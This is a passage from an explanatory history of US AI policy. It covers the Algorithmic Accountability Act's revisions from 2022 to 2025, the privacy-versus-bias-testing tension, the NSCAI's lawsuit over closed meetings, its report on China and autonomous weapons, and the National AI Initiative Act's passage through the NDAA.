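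The sponsors introduced a rewritten bill in February 2022 after consulting dozens of experts, advocacy groups and others, according to *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022), from Representative Clarke's office. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* (2022), a summary from Senator Baldwin's office, shows changes on most of the points in New's essay, though the sponsors may not have had the essay in mind.

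| New's objection in 2019 | The 2022 bill |
|---|---|
| Human decisions escape scrutiny | Still covers only decisions that involve software, but the company must describe the process that the software replaces |
| Companies update software too often to assess every change | Treats assessment as continuous work, and has the FTC consider what is possible at each stage of development |
| Smaller firms are exempt | Keeps size thresholds, with a lower one for firms that supply decision software to others |
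| Assessments stay secret | Companies send summaries to the FTC, which publishes an annual report and a public registry |
| "High-risk" includes harmless uses, such as a clothing store counting its male and female customers | Covers decisions about access to, or the cost and terms of, important things such as jobs, housing, credit and health care |

Hendrix (2022) reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* that the general thresholds included $50 million in revenue or $250 million in market value. The bill text set the revenue threshold for suppliers at $5 million. The competitor with 900,000 files, which was exempt in 2019, would therefore have had to assess its scores under the new version because it sells them to landlords for housing decisions.

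The bill would also have given the FTC 75 more staff, 50 of them in a new Bureau of Technology, and let state attorneys general sue. Its weakest part was the standard for companies. They would have had to "attempt" to eliminate or reduce serious harms, and if they could not complete a required step, they could have recorded the reason instead. The sponsors explained, correctly, that nobody had yet settled what a good enough assessment looks like, but the standard would also have let a reluctant company do less.

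Assessments would be voluntary under the approach New preferred. A company that had done one properly would get the benefit of the doubt if its system harmed people, and would have 30 or 60 days to fix the system before the FTC could act. This would cost businesses less, but it would work only if they thought the FTC was likely to take action against them otherwise.

### Where the bill stands

The 2019 bill had 32 House sponsors, all Democrats, and never got out of subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019). The 2022 bill had 40, none of them Republicans, and ended in the same subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The sponsors tried again after ChatGPT's release, presenting the bill as a modest alternative to licensing AI or setting up a new agency in *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023),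 published by Senator Wyden's office. One of their examples was a system that denied patients pain medication because it had counted their pets' prescriptions as their own.

Wyden introduced the current Senate version in June 2025, and Clarke introduced the House version that September. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) listed no further action as of September 2026. Both versions will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

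### Privacy against bias testing

The 2022 bill was also before the Senate Commerce Committee that March, when Morning Tech quoted Alice Hau, a fellow with the committee. The item was about the federal privacy law that Congress was negotiating, but it raised a problem for both measures. The newsletter excerpt on the TechCongress site noted that restricting researchers' access to personal data could make the resulting AI less effective and less impartial. Zoe Lofgren, a House Democrat whose district touches Silicon Valley, suggested a similar discussion about balancing rapid AI development with strong privacy protection.

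Privacy laws commonly require companies to collect no more personal data than they need. The company that scores renters does not need to know anyone's race to produce a score, so a strict law might bar it from asking. But without that information it cannot easily find out whether it turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar records. The NIST scientists had the same problem because only the mugshots in their collection recorded race. For the other photographs, they had to use country of birth as a rough substitute and limit that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

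Training a system raises the same conflict. Buolamwini told the Oversight Committee that one NIST set of test faces was 75 percent male and 80 percent lighter-skinned. Developers who want their software to work for everyone need more pictures of the people such collections underrepresent, and those people may not want to supply them. She also described Ever, a photo-sharing company whose users learned after uploading family pictures that it had used them to train facial recognition software for sale.

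A law could allow companies to hold sensitive data only for bias testing, and the Blueprint later recommended keeping such data separate. People would still have to trust a company with the information, and regulators would have to check that the company did not share it or use it for anything else. The 2022 Algorithmic Accountability Act would have made companies evaluate both privacy risks and performance, but it did not say what to do when improving one made the other worse.

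## The national security commission and the National AI Initiative Act

Congress passed several of its most important AI measures in these years as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. The NDAA that President Trump signed in August 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the president and Congress. The NDAA that became law in January 2021 contained the National AI Initiative Act, which organized federal AI research.

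### How Congress set up the commission

The 2018 law required the commission to work out how the United States could advance AI to meet its defense and security needs. It had to consider subjects including foreign competition, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. The secretary of defense chose two of the 15 members and the secretary of commerce chose one. The senior Republican and Democrat on each of six congressional committees chose the other 12 (McFadden, 2019, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). Congress gave the commission $10 million from the Pentagon's budget but did not make it part of the Pentagon. The commission was due to close in October 2020, but the next NDAA extended it by a year.

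Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members worked for large technology companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud computing business, Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs, and Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business. The rest included a former FCC commissioner, a university president and the head of In-Q-Tel, which invests in startups for the intelligence agencies.

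The commission's members all had other jobs. The full commission met about every other month, and its four working groups met monthly. The commission sent Congress advice throughout its work because it thought AI was changing too fast to wait for a final report. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) contains 66 recommendations and an appendix of legislative language that members of Congress could put directly into a bill.

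### The lawsuit over closed meetings

EPIC, the advocacy group that had followed the 2016 White House reports, asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers in February 2019 and asked the commission itself in September. It relied on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records that an agency already holds, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which makes groups that advise the government announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers.

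By then the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private and without publishing an agenda or minutes. EPIC sued on September 27. In October Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order faster release of the records because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm.

The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act. On December 3 McFadden ruled that it was, mainly because of the wording of the two statutes. The records law covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used the same term for the commission. The 2018 defense law had also created a commission on cybersecurity and expressly exempted it from records requests, which showed that Congress knew how to exempt a commission but had not done so here.

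Government lawyers then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee, so the commission could keep its meetings closed. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected that too on June 1, 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the commission to Janus, the two-faced Roman god, because it had to look backward by handing over old records and forward by opening its future meetings. The government also relied on an exception for committees whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. McFadden answered that the members of a temporary commission were temporary employees. EPIC lost some secondary claims but got the order it wanted, and the commission held its first public meeting on July 20.

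The commission had begun releasing records in January 2020, and in March the court told it to process 800 pages a month. EPIC reported that the first papers from the working groups mentioned the privacy risks of AI only once. In one email exchange, people whose names the commission had blacked out discussed a footnote in its 2019 report that sharply criticized Europe's data protection law. An unsigned report on China called the consequences of the country's AI surveillance "draconian" and described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. A presentation from an outside party promoted AI tools for screening job applicants and gave fast hiring and good decisions equal importance.

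Those papers show what the commission received and circulated, but they are weaker evidence of what its members believed. EPIC also chose which passages to publicize while it was suing the commission. EPIC's count of "more than 200 secret meetings" seems to include briefings by outsiders, since it had earlier called nearly the same number "briefings".

In the *Preface* to its final report, NSCAI names transparency as one of its two guiding principles and cites five public sessions and more than 2,500 pages of released records. The government had argued in court that the commission did not have to hold public sessions or release records. EPIC and the government settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), and the settlement covered EPIC's legal fees.

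### The final report on China and spending

The commission approved its final report at a public meeting on March 1, 2021. The report is 756 pages long, according to AlterNet's *National Security Commission warns the US is not prepared* (2021).

The argument starts from the idea that a machine that can perceive, judge and act faster than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. Advances in AI also build on one another, so an early lead tends to grow. NSCAI concluded in its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, called China a peer in many areas of AI and already the leader in some applications. They also worried that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced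 chips.

The commission wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI widely by 2025. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president, an academy to train technologists for government, and a civilian reserve of people with digital skills. It asked Congress to make it easier for highly skilled immigrants to work and stay in the country. It also recommended that the United States coordinate with allies to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment, and that it make it a policy to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

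The commission wanted the government to double its spending on non-defense AI research every year, from an implied $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission also wanted $8 billion a year for defense AI research by 2025. Schmidt and Work said reviving domestic chip manufacturing would cost perhaps $35 billion. They described $40 billion for AI research as a "modest down payment" and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

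Congress provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but research spending fell far short of the commission's schedule. The schedule called for $16 billion in 2025, and the government spent about $3.3 billion, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* from CSIS, a think tank. Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. CSIS still described the United States as trying to "stay ahead", so the commission may have overestimated how much the lead depended on federal money in the short run. CSIS argues that public research remains essential because it produces early ideas that companies later build on but that no single company has enough reason to pay for.

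The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected to the whole framing, comparing the warnings about China to Cold War claims of a missile gap. It predicted that following the commission's advice would turn top universities into outposts of the Pentagon. That prediction goes well beyond the recommendations, which oppose cutting scientific ties with China and ask for stricter visa checks and more disclosure. The Nation also worried that even careful screening would lead to discrimination against Chinese scholars, and the commission's call for "nuanced" risk assessments does not rule that out.

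### Autonomous weapons

The commission opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing each step. Its position was already public in January, when JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons* (2021) covered the draft report.

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* gives three main reasons against banning autonomous weapons. Countries had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Nobody could check compliance, because inspectors would have to read the code inside other countries' weapons at short notice. Russia and China would probably sign without intending to comply, so a ban would restrain mainly the United States and its allies.

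The commission agreed that a person must authorize an attack, but it did not accept that a person must approve each step. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might have to stop often for a human decision, while a similar one underwater, where conditions are more predictable and fewer people are present, could operate longer without one. The commission argued that requiring approval for every step might push commanders toward cruder unguided weapons that kill more civilians. It also thought that better target recognition could reduce mistaken attacks, a leading cause of accidental harm in combat. That benefit depends on thorough testing, and the commission acknowledged that military competition could push countries to use systems they had not tested.

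The commission was firmer on nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state publicly that only a human can authorize their use and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. Nobody could verify that promise either, but the commission thought it would still make each side less afraid that the other was automating its launch decisions. This is hard to reconcile with its case against a weapons ban, where it treated unverifiable promises from the same two governments as nearly worthless. Unlike a ban, though, the nuclear promise would not require the United States to give up anything, since it already required the president's explicit approval to use nuclear weapons.

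In a November 2020 meeting with commission representatives, arms control experts had urged human control over nuclear decisions and talks with Russia and China about the risks of escalation. Klare (2021) found in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that the commission's report included all their recommendations in some form.

### Binding limits and business interests

EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed several proposals, including risk assessments, an independent auditor for government AI systems, and wider powers for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but criticized the commission for not asking Congress to prohibit or restrict any particular use of AI. EPIC thought the technology would soon outpace regulators' ability to control it.

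In *Upholding Democratic Values*, NSCAI declined to "draw all of the lines" on what agencies could do and proposed a task force on AI and civil liberties. Commissioners and members of the privacy board argued for the task force in The Hill's *Caution ahead*. Agencies could buy location data on millions of people, or face images from the web, without a warrant, and nobody had identified all the gaps in the law. The privacy board could review only counterterrorism programs, while a task force could look across the whole government before recommending new rules.

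Studying a problem before legislating has some merit, but a task force would leave agencies free to keep using facial recognition in the meantime. The commission had itself warned that police use of the technology might be outpacing the rules, and it had been willing to give Congress detailed text and dollar figures on other subjects.

Another worry was that some members stood to gain from their own advice. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sold cloud computing, and the commission recommended shared cloud systems for researchers and faster adoption of AI by the military. EPIC complained that big technology companies "dominated" the commission, though their current employees held four of the 15 seats. Records EPIC obtained showed that Schmidt's ethics disclosure form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually no longer than about a dozen pages. The length suggests extensive business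 interests but is not evidence that they influenced his advice.

Schmidt and Work wrote that the commission's business leaders were the members most frustrated by the government's slow progress, because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. That experience was a reason to include executives, but their companies could also profit if the government adopted AI. Open meetings from the start would have let outsiders judge how much the executives' expertise and business interests overlapped.

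### How much attention the report got

Several outlets covered the commission's final report, although The Nation wrote that the national media paid it "scant attention." VentureBeat, a technology site, published a story on the day of release, and The Washington Times (2021) published one the next day. AlterNet noted that CNBC had reported on it, and The Hill's *US ‘unprepared’ to defend against new AI threats, report finds* quoted it at length. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* covered it for people who manage government technology. Most of these stories came from outlets with a political or professional readership, so The Nation may still have been right about coverage for the general public.

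What Morning Tech printed about the congressional commission or the National AI Initiative Act remains unknown, although the commission, with its 15 named members and draft legislation, was a natural subject for the newsletter.

### What the National AI Initiative Act did

By then, Congress had adopted some of the commission's earlier advice in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. For example, the commission had asked for the head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report to the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary, and the law put the center under the deputy secretary.

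The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 is a separate division of that law. President Trump vetoed the NDAA on December 23, 2020, for reasons unrelated to AI. He objected that it did not repeal Section 230, which protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and that it would rename military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, and the Act became law on January 1, 2021.

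It set up a ten-year program to coordinate AI research across civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and created four bodies to help run or advise it:

| Body | Job |
|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Office, within OSTP | Support the other bodies and act as the contact point for agencies, companies and universities |
| Interagency committee | Coordinate federal AI work and write a strategic plan, as an earlier group had done in 2016 |
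| National AI Advisory Committee | Give the president outside advice on competitiveness, research, the workforce and ethics |
| National AI Research Resource Task Force | Plan a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers |

The commission had recommended a pilot version of the research resource in 2020, but Congress ordered only a plan. The White House office opened in January 2021. GovCIO Media traced it to an executive order that Trump had signed in 2019, but the Act also required the office.

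The Act authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for the National Science Foundation to fund AI institutes, university research and education. It authorized about $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy and about $390 million for NIST, the agency that had tested facial recognition software. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress still had to provide the money in its annual budget laws. The Act also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which it published in January 2023.

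### Why the defense law worked

Congress had passed a defense authorization every year for six decades, and members of both parties want to be seen supporting the military. To add a measure to the defense bill, sponsors need the leaders negotiating the final text to accept it, but they do not need floor time or a separate Senate vote. After that, a member who dislikes the measure has to vote against the whole bill to stop it. As a result, a measure can pass with little debate of its own.

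Representatives Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Democrat, and Frank Lucas, a Republican, introduced the National AI Initiative Act as a separate bill in March 2020. It did not pass in that form, but the House added it to the defense bill that July.

The National AI Initiative Act's content mattered as much as its attachment to the NDAA. It authorized research spending, gave agencies new tasks and required nothing of private companies, and it had sponsors from both parties. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have put duties on companies, had no Republican sponsors, and police groups had fought a moratorium on facial recognition. Attaching either proposal to the NDAA might not have saved it, because negotiators who need votes from both parties have good reason to leave out such provisions. On facial recognition, the National AI Initiative Act only directed a law enforcement subcommittee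 of the new advisory committee to advise the president on whether government use needed more oversight or limits.
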